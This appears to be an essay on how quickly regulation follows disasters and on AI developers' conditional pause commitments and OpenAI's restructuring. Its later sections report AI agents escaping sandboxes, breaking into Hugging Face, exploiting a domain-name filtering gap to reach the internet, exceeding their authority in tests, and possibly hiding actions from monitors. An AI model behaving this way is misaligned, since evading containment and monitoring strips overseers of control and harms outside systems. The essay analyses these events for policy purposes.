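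Other provisions addressed the scandal more directly. After the story broke, Kefauver added sections that FDA staff had written to prevent a similar disaster. Patients in drug trials now had to give informed consent, which many people who took Merrell's tablets had never given. Under the old law, a company could start selling a drug if the FDA did not object within 60 days. The new law gave the agency 180 days and banned sales until it approved the drug.

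The final law did not include price controls, which had been Kefauver's main aim. Wilkening (2021) describes it as a significant departure from what Kefauver intended. Mintz thinks the industry fought price controls hardest because it found them far more threatening than tests of safety and effectiveness. He also claims that his article transformed Congress. He has an obvious stake in that claim, but the timing supports it, because the same Congress had been weakening the bill a few weeks earlier.

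### Chernobyl and the 1986 conventions

The Chernobyl reactor in Soviet Ukraine exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government did not publicly acknowledge the accident until the evening of 28 April, after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout. Foreign governments were angry about both the radiation and the Soviet silence, and focused first on the silence.

On 26 September, five months after the accident, member states of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) adopted two conventions. The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident covers all nuclear reactors, including military ones such as those on submarines, as well as fuel plants, waste sites and the transport of nuclear fuel and waste. If an accident releases radiation that could cross a border and affect another country's safety, the government concerned must immediately tell the countries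 at risk what happened, when and where, and keep supplying the data they need to protect people. The convention took effect only a month after it was adopted.

The companion convention on assistance lets a country in a nuclear emergency ask other governments or the IAEA for help. A government that receives a request must quickly say whether it can help and on what terms, but it need not send anything. The convention also covers matters that would otherwise cause delay, such as who directs the foreign teams, who pays them and whether they have legal immunity.

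Neither convention made reactors safer. They set no standards for design or operation, gave inspectors no new powers and left compensation for fallout damage to other agreements. Reporting an accident with a nuclear weapon remained voluntary. Countries did not adopt a convention on the safety of nuclear power plants until 1994, and it relies on them to review each other's reports and has no penalties.

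The negotiators could work quickly because the IAEA had already published voluntary guidelines on emergency assistance in 1984 and on sharing information about radiation releases in 1985. Experts turned these guidelines into two draft treaties in four weeks in the summer of 1986. The treaties would also cost governments little to carry out. Every government wanted to be warned of accidents in neighbouring countries, and the Soviet government, which had been badly embarrassed, supported the idea. A treaty on reactor design would have required countries to pay for changes to their own plants and to agree on why the reactor had exploded. Soviet officials told the IAEA in August 1986 that the operators were mainly to blame. The agency's safety advisers gave far more weight to design faults when they revised their account in 1992.

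### COVID-19 and research on dangerous pathogens

COVID-19 killed far more people than thalidomide and Chernobyl. Gulf News' *World leaders renew commitment to pandemic preparedness* cites World Health Organization figures of more than 20 million excess deaths between 2020 and 2023 and over $10 trillion in economic losses. Yet the rules on risky virus research changed more slowly after COVID-19 than after some laboratory accidents that killed nobody.

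Gain-of-function experiments give a pathogen new abilities, often to learn how it might evolve. The argument over them became public in 2011, when scientists altered H5N1 bird flu so it could spread through the air between ferrets. In the summer of 2014, US federal laboratories mishandled anthrax and bird flu samples, and staff found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storage room. That October the government paused new funding for experiments that could make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. It lifted the pause in December 2017 and instead required a federal review before funding the riskiest projects.

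That review system was in force when the pandemic began, and the government did not replace it for years. The Biden administration issued a broader policy in May 2024, to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that suspended funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research and demanded a new policy within 120 days. Officials approved the new policy on 20 July 2026, more than ten months after the deadline.

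*Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a statement from NIH, the main federal funder of medical research, calls the policy the first explicit prohibition of such work. According to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese news report, the policy bans federal funding for seven kinds of experiment. They include making a pathogen spread more easily, helping it evade the immune system, reviving an extinct one such as the 1918 flu virus, and creating "mirror life", microbes built from mirror images of natural molecules. Researchers who break the rules can lose their grants and be barred from new ones for five years.

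The ban still covers only federally funded research. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that a working group will study what to do about private laboratories, and that the government planned to put the policy into effect in mid-November 2026. A later president can withdraw the policy because it is an executive policy rather than a law.

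The rules may also cover the wrong research. The American Society for Microbiology objects that their broad categories would hamper work on preventing and treating disease. About half of the 40 projects suspended in 2025 concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter oversight, told the Chinese news site Huxiu that the vague wording could make the rules either too loose or too strict.

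The delay probably owes more to the dispute over the pandemic's cause than to resistance from scientists. The virologist Simon Wain-Hobson, a critic of this research, complains in *Headwinds and harm* that little happened in the United States after COVID-19 until 2025 and that researchers have opposed restrictions throughout. But they also opposed the 2014 pause, and the government imposed it within months. Nobody doubted that laboratories had made the mistakes of 2014, whereas scientists still disagree about whether COVID-19 came from a laboratory or from animals. People who suspect a laboratory want limits on experiments, while those who think the virus came from animals have less reason to make such limits a priority.

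DeLeo and colleagues add that the pandemic fit Birkland's definition poorly, because experts had expected something like it, it spread over months, and it harmed people everywhere at once. The researchers counted mentions of COVID-19 and earlier outbreaks in the *Congressional Record* and *The New York Times* from 1995 to 2020, and found that the pandemic had a profound effect on what politicians and journalists discussed. They did not find that it had led to robust learning about future outbreaks. Because their study ended in the pandemic's first year, lawmakers' slow response since then is better evidence for that conclusion than the study's own data.

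### The unfinished pandemic agreement

Governments decided in December 2021 to negotiate a World Health Organization pandemic agreement, and they adopted it on 20 May 2025. According to KBIA's *There's a global pandemic treaty that's signed -- and in 'limbo.'* (2026), they got that far only by postponing the most contentious part, an annex on sharing pathogens and the products that companies develop from them. The argument about where the COVID-19 virus came from cannot explain the trouble with the agreement, since countries need tests and vaccines whatever a virus's origin.

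Poorer countries remember that rich ones bought up the early COVID-19 vaccines. They want a guarantee that if they share a virus sample or its genetic sequence, they will receive some of the resulting vaccines, drugs and tests. Some want to keep the data in a database open only to users who sign a contract with the WHO. Richer countries and drug companies want scientists to have the data immediately and with few conditions. They point out that Chinese researchers published the genome of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, which helped others develop vaccines quickly. Both sides have a good case, and whichever concedes first would lose its best bargaining position.

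The WHO Pandemic Agreement will not open for signature until countries adopt its annex on pathogen access and benefit sharing (PABS), according to PAHO, the WHO's regional office for the Americas. The agreement then needs 60 ratifications to take effect. The United States has left the WHO and is not part of the talks. A ninth round of negotiations ended on 13 November 2026 without a finished text. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives May 2027 as the new target, and Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* reports that negotiators will meet again in January, February and March.

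Meanwhile, countries agreed to a less demanding change. In 2024 they amended the existing International Health Regulations, which govern how they report outbreaks, to add a higher level of alert for pandemics. As after Chernobyl, governments were more willing to promise each other warnings than to accept large burdens.

### What sped up the rules and what slowed them down

The table lists the two responses to COVID-19 separately because they faced different obstacles. Their times run from 11 March 2020, when the WHO first described the outbreak as a pandemic.

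| Response | Text drafted beforehand | Clarity of cause | Organised opposition | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 drug law | A bill based on hearings since 1959 | Clear | Drug companies, mainly against price controls | 87 days from the press story |
| 1986 nuclear conventions | Voluntary guidelines from 1984 and 1985 | Source clear, technical fault disputed | Little | Five months |
| US ban on funding risky pathogen research | Review rules from 2017 and 2024 | Disputed | Many researchers | Six years and four months |
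| WHO pandemic agreement | No treaty text | Of little importance | Richer and poorer countries opposed each other | Five years and two months to adopt, annex unfinished |

Both fast responses used older texts. The blogger gabsherm, in *The Pre-Positioning Problem*, finds the same pattern in three other cases. The 2008 bank rescue grew from a proposal the US Treasury had written months before the crash. A 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks drew on recommendations that a federal commission had published nine months before the SolarWinds hack of government networks came to light. The PATRIOT Act, which Congress passed within weeks of the 11 September 2001 attacks, contained surveillance powers that officials had wanted for some time. In all three cases, as gabsherm notes, the proposals came through relationships inside government, so outside campaigners cannot assume that publishing a good draft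 online will work as well.

These cases also make preparation look more powerful than it is, because a law passed in each of them. Preparation was not enough after many school shootings, when campaigners had gun-control bills ready, or in 2020, when American officials had rules on pathogen research to build on. A draft seems almost necessary for a fast response, but it works only if people broadly agree on what went wrong and those who would lose from the law are too weak or too embarrassed to block it.

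Preparation does not guarantee that new rules will fit the disaster. After thalidomide caused birth defects, Congress required stronger proof that drugs work, and after the attacks of September 11, 2001, it granted powers that some officials had sought for other purposes. After an AI incident, Congress might likewise pass whatever bill was furthest along, even one that dealt with a different danger. The failure of Kefauver's price controls and the narrow scope of the nuclear conventions also suggest that duties to test models and report accidents would pass more easily than limits on what companies may train.

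### Where the comparison with AI fails

Time is the most serious difference. Kefauver had held hearings for 31 months before Mintz's article appeared. If the near-human-level period lasts two years, a similar effort that begins when the period does will finish too late. Even after the law passed, the FDA did not begin its review of older drugs until 1966, and it was still completing that review in the 1980s. Patients suffered from the delay, but the drugs did not become more potent while officials examined them. As gabsherm points out, campaigners in most fields can lose a vote and try again after the next election, when the danger is much the same. With AI, the systems on sale after that election may be far more capable than the ones the bill described.

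The other difference is commercial. Evidence of danger had destroyed thalidomide's value in the United States by the time Congress acted. Merrell had withdrawn its application in March 1962, and nobody there still hoped to make money from the drug. Chernobyl's other reactors remained valuable after the accident because Ukraine needed their electricity, and the last of them ran until December 2000. With AI, the same abilities can make a system both dangerous and valuable. A model that can find flaws in software is useful to the companies that write the software and to the criminals who attack it. An incident that proves how capable a model is could therefore attract customers and investors as well as regulators.

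Pathogen research is the closest of these precedents to AI, because its defenders argue that the risky experiments are also the useful ones. Although it involves far less money than AI, the United States took almost 12 years to get from a temporary pause to a ban, and the ban does not cover private laboratories.

Rapid AI progress might help lawmakers. DeLeo and colleagues cite research showing that policy windows tend to open only after people have experienced a problem several times. Drug disasters and reactor accidents have been decades apart, but if AI improves quickly and companies deploy it widely, several incidents could come within a year or two. That would give lawmakers more than one chance to act, provided that the early incidents were small enough to survive and people could agree on their causes.

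## Company promises to stop when models become dangerous

An AI company can stop a training run within a day, whereas Congress took 87 days to pass a drug law that one senator had been working on for years. Several frontier developers have made conditional commitments to stop if a model becomes dangerous. Under such a commitment, the company names a dangerous capability, such as giving someone with basic scientific training substantial help in making a biological weapon, and tests its models for it. If a model reaches that capability threshold before suitable safeguards are ready, the company stops training it or withholds it until they are.

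Such a promise can avoid the argument over whether to pause now or later, because the date depends on test results. But it works only if the tests detect the danger in time and the company keeps its word when stopping has become expensive.

### Karnofsky's case for conditional pauses

In *We're Not Ready* (Karnofsky, 2023), Holden Karnofsky explained why he had spent months trying to get companies to adopt such promises, which they publish as "responsible scaling policies". At the time he worked at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, and he has since joined Anthropic. He disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. One reader who shared his view of the danger wondered how far those interests explained his preference for company policies over an immediate pause.

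Karnofsky preferred an immediate global pause to conditional ones. "If it were all up to me, the world would pause now," he wrote. The pause would be backed by law and would cover making general-purpose AI more capable, building the chips most useful for large training runs, and developing algorithms that would help. Work would resume only when researchers knew how to make some further progress with negligible risk of catastrophe, and would stop again before the risk rose. He thought this cycle might reasonably last for decades.

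Like Shulman, he feared that campaigners for an immediate pause would get only a partial one, which might bind only some countries or the most worried developers, or stop large training runs but not work on chips and algorithms. He thought a moratorium passed by Congress with broad public support would probably be good, even if enforcement was weak at first and no other country had joined. He thought one imposed by executive order, which the next president would probably cancel, would be bad. He had little confidence in either judgement.

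Conditional pauses appealed to Karnofsky because people who disagree about the danger can all support them. People who think catastrophic AI is far-fetched can promise to stop if tests reveal it, since they expect that never to happen. Others believe that alignment researchers need stronger models to study, and a conditional promise lets companies build those models. People who mainly want the United States to stay ahead of other countries give up nothing until a model looks dangerous. Karnofsky thought the most valuable step was to get all of them to agree that a pause needs preparation, because they could revise the exact conditions later. He also expected companies to learn from the flaws in their first policies, and governments to follow with laws stricter than the companies' own rules.

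Companies should also find it easier to agree early on. Years before the threshold, no company knows whether it or a rival will get there first, and none has to cancel anything it is already doing. At the threshold, one company has a valuable model, customers waiting for it and a good idea of what each week of delay will cost. Keeping the promise can then become expensive, and the company that made it can rewrite it.

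### How Anthropic and OpenAI changed their promises

Anthropic's first responsible scaling policy, published in September 2023, sorted models into AI Safety Levels based on the biosafety levels of American laboratories. According to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), a level 2 model may give instructions for making a biological weapon, but unreliably or in no more detail than an internet search. A level 3 model could substantially help someone with basic technical knowledge make one. If a model reached level 3 before Anthropic had the required protections, the company had to take temporary measures, such as weakening the model or postponing its release.

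Readers of Karnofsky's post disagreed about how firm the 2023 version of the policy was. One insisted that its conditions for pausing were very clear. Another replied that several of the conditions seemed to amount to consulting experts, and that the policy did not say how long a pause would last or what would end it.

Anthropic faced an early test in February 2025, when members of its safety team warned Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was almost ready for release, might help people make biological weapons. Amodei ordered more testing, although rivals were rushing out models and he was completing a funding round that valued the company at more than $61 billion. After almost a week, the team concluded that the model was less capable than it had feared, and Anthropic released it. Amodei called the decision painful, even though it delayed the release by only a few days. That May, Anthropic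 had its level 3 protections ready, so it could release Claude Opus 4 with them as a precaution and did not have to stop.

Before version 3.0 of the policy took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic promised to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards, whatever other companies did. Under the new version, that promise no longer applies when Anthropic lacks a significant lead over its competitors. The company promised instead to publish regular reports on risk and a roadmap for its safety work. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, argued that stopping training while competitors raced ahead would help nobody. Shulman's objection to voluntary pauses is similar.

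Chris Painter of METR worried that without a fixed threshold, danger could grow gradually without ever setting off an alarm. The new condition also requires a significant lead, which nobody has in a close race, when companies are most tempted to cut corners. If Bostrom is right that any current lead is a few months at most, the remaining promise may rarely apply.

OpenAI had already made a similar change in April 2025 to its Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023. According to TechRider's *Manipularea și dezinformarea, eliminate de OpenAI din lista riscurilor critice*, a Romanian account of a *Fortune* report, the old rules barred OpenAI from releasing any model above "medium" risk. The revised rules allowed it to release a high-risk model with suitable safeguards, and OpenAI did not rule out releasing a model with "critical" risk if a competitor had released something similar.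 Karnofsky had hoped companies would revise their conditions as they learned more, but these two revisions made the conditions easier to avoid as competition grew.

### OpenAI's pauses in August and September

Even so, both companies stopped work in 2026. OpenAI had already paused internal use of a model designed for long tasks while it built new safeguards. In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, thezvi praised the company for pausing and for describing the problem in detail, but complained that developers now expect models to be misaligned and respond only when a misaligned model interferes with a planned use.

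The August pauses had two causes. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI responded by halting research-cluster work that let frontier models run code or use tools with internet access. It restored a restricted way of running code fairly quickly, then reviewed the remaining work case by case.

The other cause was a test result. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, said the company could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such systems given only a general goal. OpenAI paused all internal work on Astra that did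 not meet stricter security rules. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) notes that the framework required this slowdown and that OpenAI voluntarily told the White House about it. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests the slowdown may be the first public case of a frontier developer slowing a model specifically over cyber risks.

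Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a broader stop. For two weeks, the company had paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Engineers used the time to isolate training environments from one another and from the internet, and to extend automated monitoring to more of the work. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers. If an alarm suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

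OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, once the new requirements were in place, but kept holding back some smaller experiments. By then it had concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold, yet it began releasing the model less than four weeks after the first warning. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains why the company considered the model safe enough to release. In one test, researchers gave models very hard hacking exercises and left decoy systems within reach, to see whether the models would attack the decoys instead of doing the task. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach the decoys in 56% of trials and Astra in none. That is a large improvement, but OpenAI designed the test, ran it and decided what result was good enough.

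The September pause followed another escape. On 20 September, an agent working on a search task was supposed to have access only to a stored copy of the web. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*, it found a gap in the filtering of domain-name requests, which translate web addresses into numerical ones, and used it to reach a public chatbot. *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), from the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报, adds that an automated alarm sounded within 15 minutes and reached human reviewers three minutes later. OpenAI permanently abandoned that training run, although the run's reward system had correctly penalised the behaviour. It then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed the repair and tested its defences further. ChatGPT and the service that gives other companies access to OpenAI's models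 kept running.

The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI ended that pause on 1 October, resuming training and internal use of its frontier models. The company counts the 11 days from the day of the escape, but it announced the wider pause on 25 September, so most of its training may have stopped for as little as six days.

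Before restarting training, OpenAI told teams of AI agents to try to break out of its research environments. They did, using previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's own services to move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and reported that the agents had found no trivially easy way to reach the internet while hiding from its monitors. But outsiders had less reason to be confident. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control untrustworthy AI, had found several other weaknesses in a review earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups that it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not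 verified the fixes when they published their findings on 22 October, three weeks after training resumed.

*The Wall Street Journal* reported on 28 September that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably keep to what it was authorised to do in internal tests. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about seven weeks later.

### Anthropic's pauses and delays

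Anthropic's summer pause also followed escapes by its models. The company reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs and disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had left misconfigured test environments and reached real systems on the internet. 北京商报 reports that Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work, froze some of its reinforcement-learning environments and paused non-essential training. At the end of August, Anthropic said it had paused its higher-risk environments for several weeks.

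In autumn, by contrast, Anthropic put off pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei announced the delay on 30 November and said no incident or suspected incident had prompted it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Staff moved to security and monitoring, and they found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in the company's internal systems. Anthropic also postponed the full internal use of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones. These steps came around the time of its stock-market debut in November, when new shareholders might have preferred speed.

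Amodei also announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones. He may lengthen the wait, which is much shorter than the one he proposes for legislation. How much it slows progress depends on how quickly one model follows another. If each generation takes 140 days and the newest model would otherwise start helping as soon as it is ready, a 14-day wait adds at most 10% to the cycle, and less if older models do useful research in the meantime. If AI shortened the cycle to 28 days, the same wait could add up to half. The rule therefore slows Anthropic little at present but would slow a runaway acceleration much more.

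Amodei still rejects a general pause. Common Dreams quotes him calling one "both infeasible and undesirable", because he thinks that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first and that it can be built safely. He added that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This is also a conditional commitment, but it has no stated test or threshold.

### Whether a company would stop for longer

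| Work stopped or withheld | Trigger | Length |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: internal Astra work below the new security standard | Cyber test results | Varied by task |
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on models for release | Hugging Face break-in and Astra's results | Two weeks |
| OpenAI: largest planned training run | Same | Until 28 August |
| OpenAI: training, evaluation and tool use of top models | Agent reached the internet | At most 11 days |
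| OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Model exceeded its authority in tests | Shelved |
| Anthropic: higher-risk training environments | Escapes during outside evaluations | Several weeks |
| Anthropic: pretraining of next model | No incident | At least six weeks, to January |
| Anthropic: use of each new model in AI research | No incident | 14 days |

The restrictions on Astra after 7 August are the best evidence that a conditional commitment can work. OpenAI had defined the threshold beforehand, its tests suggested that a model might have reached it, and the company slowed down before anyone proved that it had. But OpenAI was still dealing with the Hugging Face break-in, so it is unclear whether it would have slowed down as much because of the test result alone. Anthropic's six-week delay shows that a company can also stop without an incident, although no published threshold required that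 delay. Most of the other stops began after a model had gone somewhere it should not have or done something without authorization.

All of these stops were shorter than the ones that people in this debate want. Eleven days is about 6% of the six months that the 2023 letter demanded. A stop of that length is also little evidence about Shulman's worry over lost leads, because a company that is two months ahead is still ahead after 11 days. OpenAI described the cost of its August work as great, and the extra monitoring uses computing power that could have gone to research, but both companies kept selling their existing products throughout and neither gave up the income from them. A six-month stop would force both to choose between safety and their position in the market, and Anthropic's revised policy allows it to continue in that situation.

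A short stop may matter more now than it once did. METR's central estimate implies that Anthropic makes as much progress in six weeks as it would in about 11 weeks at the pace of 2024 and most of 2025. However, Anthropic delayed only pretraining. Its researchers can keep improving algorithms and later stages of training, so the company could recover some of the lost time once the run begins. In 2023, Karnofsky had the same worry about partial pauses.

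Deciding what would justify restarting may be a bigger obstacle to a longer stop than its length. OpenAI's engineers could close a gap in a filter or isolate a server, and then test whether the repair worked. If researchers suspected that a model was hiding its aims, they would have no comparable repair to test, and the company would have to decide how much uncertainty to accept while its rivals advanced. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argue in Common Dreams that scientists do not know how to reliably predict what dangers a model may pose. They criticise Amodei's plan for regulators to approve models one at a time, which they fear would let companies continue dangerous work with official approval. The objection is stronger when a company judges its own model, because it has more to gain from a favourable answer than a regulator does.

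The pauses left both companies better able to stop again. OpenAI now has alarms that can halt suspicious activity within the hour, and it has said that it may pause training again as its models improve. This supports Grace's view that pausing creates the means to pause again, at least inside a company. Amodei says Anthropic will extend its pretraining delay in January if he is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by then.

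## OpenAI's 2025 restructuring and other approvals companies need

A company can rewrite its own safety policy, as Anthropic and OpenAI have both done, but it needs official approval to change its legal form, connect a data centre to the grid or sell shares to the public. The officials responsible may be able to ask for something in return without waiting for a new law. Companies often agree because waiting for a court ruling loses them money, even if they expect to win.

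An official can ask for more when delay would cost the company more. Suppose an agency can lawfully hold up a project for six months, and each month of delay costs the company $1 billion. The company would rather accept any safety condition costing less than $6 billion than wait. If delay cost only $50 million a month, its limit would be $300 million, and it would refuse a $1 billion condition.

But higher stakes also give companies reason to spend more on lobbying. A 20% chance of getting the approval abolished before the company had to accept the $1 billion condition would be worth up to $200 million, compared with at most $60 million for a $300 million condition. As AI nears human level and each month becomes more valuable, officials can demand more, but companies also have more reason to try to abolish the officials' powers. An old power that applies to thousands of other organisations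 is probably safer from lobbyists than a new one that applies only to AI.

### Why two states had a say

OpenAI's restructuring depended on an old power of this kind, the supervision of charities. The company began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. From 2019 it raised money through a commercial arm that the nonprofit controlled. In December 2024 it proposed making that arm an independent public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose. The nonprofit would have kept a minority stake and run charitable projects in health, education and science.

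Delaware's attorney general represents the people a nonprofit is meant to benefit. In OpenAI's case that means everyone, as the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) notes. California's attorney general supervises charities that do business or hold assets in the state, even if they are incorporated elsewhere. This covers OpenAI, which has its headquarters in San Francisco. The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the agreement OpenAI eventually signed, is based on that authority.

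Delay was expensive for OpenAI because half of a $40 billion investment led by the Japanese company SoftBank depended on the restructuring. Kathy Jennings, the Delaware attorney general, began her review in October 2024 and took more than a year to finish. In May 2025, after pressure from her and Rob Bonta, the California attorney general, OpenAI dropped its plan to end the nonprofit's control.

The two officials also used the review to raise child safety with OpenAI. After news reports linked chatbot conversations to suicides, they wrote to its board about the issue and reminded it that the restructuring was "subject to review", according to Mondaq's *Too Much Chatter?*. In the final agreement with California, OpenAI promised to keep reducing risks to teenagers.

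### The conditions of October 2025

The most important condition concerns the nonprofit board's Safety and Security Committee, which can require safeguards and halt a model's release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it. This power is valuable because it does not depend on those thresholds, which OpenAI had loosened six months earlier. The company must also give the committee an effective right to approve the for-profit's actions on safety and security, and must tell California before materially changing the committee's authority.

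The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot be a director of the for-profit, but he may observe all its board and committee meetings and receives the information its directors get. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) had already announced an independent committee under his leadership, so the states mostly preserved a safeguard that the original plan would have put at risk.

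They also changed what the for-profit's directors may consider. Directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation balance its social purpose against shareholders' profits, but on safety and security, OpenAI's directors must consider only the mission. For example, if withholding a dangerous model would cost shareholders $2 billion, OpenAI's board may not weigh that loss against the danger.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta must receive at least 21 days' notice before OpenAI's nonprofit agrees to a change of control, a new mission, a reduction in its own rights or a move of its or the company's headquarters out of the state. Bonta can hire experts to examine the proposed change at the nonprofit's expense. Senior executives must be available to meet his office every quarter, and members of the nonprofit's board twice a year. OpenAI's agreement with California ends only if both sides consent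 in writing, which makes it much harder to abandon than a company policy.

OpenAI also agreed to a condition unrelated to safety, keeping both headquarters in California. Asianet Newsable cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that this assurance helped win approval. California had a financial reason to avoid refusing, which gave OpenAI bargaining power too. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI* (2026) reports that the state attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, about half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the money helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus.

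### What critics did not get

Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), by a former OpenAI employee and lawyers from two advocacy groups, counts 20 concessions and calls the outcome a substantial improvement on the original proposal. It still describes the restructuring as contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission. The table summarizes its comparison.

| | Before the restructuring | Proposal of December 2024 | Outcome of October 2025 |
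|---|---|---|---|
| Mission comes before profit | Yes | No | On safety and security only |
| Nonprofit's control | Management of the whole business | None | Appoints directors and approves safety decisions |
| Nonprofit governs artificial general intelligence | Yes | No | No |
| Nonprofit's financial stake | About 2%, plus all profits above a cap | Reportedly 9% to 19% | 26%, plus a right to more shares |

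The third row matters most when AI is near human level. OpenAI had once reserved artificial general intelligence (AGI) for its nonprofit to govern, and Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology did not extend to AGI. The company could therefore have decided not to sell it. Under the new structure, the nonprofit has no special authority over AGI beyond its general safety powers.

The states made OpenAI keep its Charter, which includes a promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious project and start helping it if that project comes close to building human-level AI first. The promise would apply when racing would be most dangerous. But *Not For Private Gain* notes that OpenAI did not write the promise into the for-profit's certificate of incorporation, so it does not legally bind the company.

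The critics also doubt that the nonprofit will use the powers it has. When the deal closed, every director but one sat on both boards, and the states required only one more separate director within a year. Holders of two-thirds of the shares can remove the for-profit's directors, but no more than a third of them in any 12 months. The nonprofit gets its extra shares only if the for-profit's value rises at least tenfold within 15 years, which gives it a reason to prefer speed. The duty to consider only the mission does not explicitly cover lobbying, so directors may be free to consider profits when deciding whether to oppose a safety law.

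Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. He overlooks the nonprofit board's dismissal of Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023. But Altman returned within five days and most of the directors who had removed him left, which supports Weissman's wider point that legal control achieves little when investors and staff oppose how it is used. Weissman had earlier wanted the for-profit to pay for its independence, and in The Markup (2025) he valued the nonprofit's control at $30 billion or more. The nonprofit received shares worth about $130 billion, but it also gave up its claim to all profits above the cap, and OpenAI has never published the value of that claim.

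### Whether anyone used the conditions in 2026

The agreement faced its first serious test in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Bonta announced a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena around the end of the month. On 16 November he sued both the nonprofit and the for-profit. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards and of answering his questions with blog posts and redacted messages. It also says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

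OpenAI's spokesman replied that the suit singles out one company for a problem every major lab has identified, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He said OpenAI had published detailed reports and would keep working with Bonta's office. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

The suit alleges unfair competition and public nuisance. It does not allege that OpenAI broke the 2025 agreement, and Bonta could have brought both claims if he had never negotiated it. This may be partly because the agreement's conditions fit the events badly. The committee has explicit power to halt releases, but the agents escaped during testing, where it has only a more general authority to oversee and require safeguards. The 21-day notice covers changes of ownership and purpose, not escaped models. The regular meetings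 are supposed to give California timely information about OpenAI's operations, yet the state says it still does not know how many incidents there were or how serious they were.

Bonta also has a weaker bargaining position than he had in 2025, when OpenAI needed his answer before it could proceed. Now he has to persuade a judge while OpenAI carries on, since he lacks the kind of emergency power over models that California's legislators have proposed. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the state is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted 80 losses of control as one violation each, the two named defendants would owe $400,000 in total. A court could count far more violations, such as one for every misled customer, and the state also wants OpenAI's profits from the alleged misconduct and an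 order to change its practices.

It is unclear what the safety committee did during these months. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) presents the August training pause as the company's decision. According to Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026), when OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September, its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, explained to reporters that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The committee may have been involved in private. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, executives approve or reject safeguards and the committee oversees their decisions, so it would not need to issue a public order unless it disagreed with them. The critics wanted OpenAI to record the committee's reasoning at the time of each major release, which would have let the attorneys general check what the committee did.

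### Data-centre approvals

Officials can delay a data centre over its land, water or grid connection. Power matters most to frontier developers, because chips can't run without electricity, however much money a developer has. In August 2026, data-centre approvals paused on the Texas grid, and in November the dispute moved to local ballot measures.

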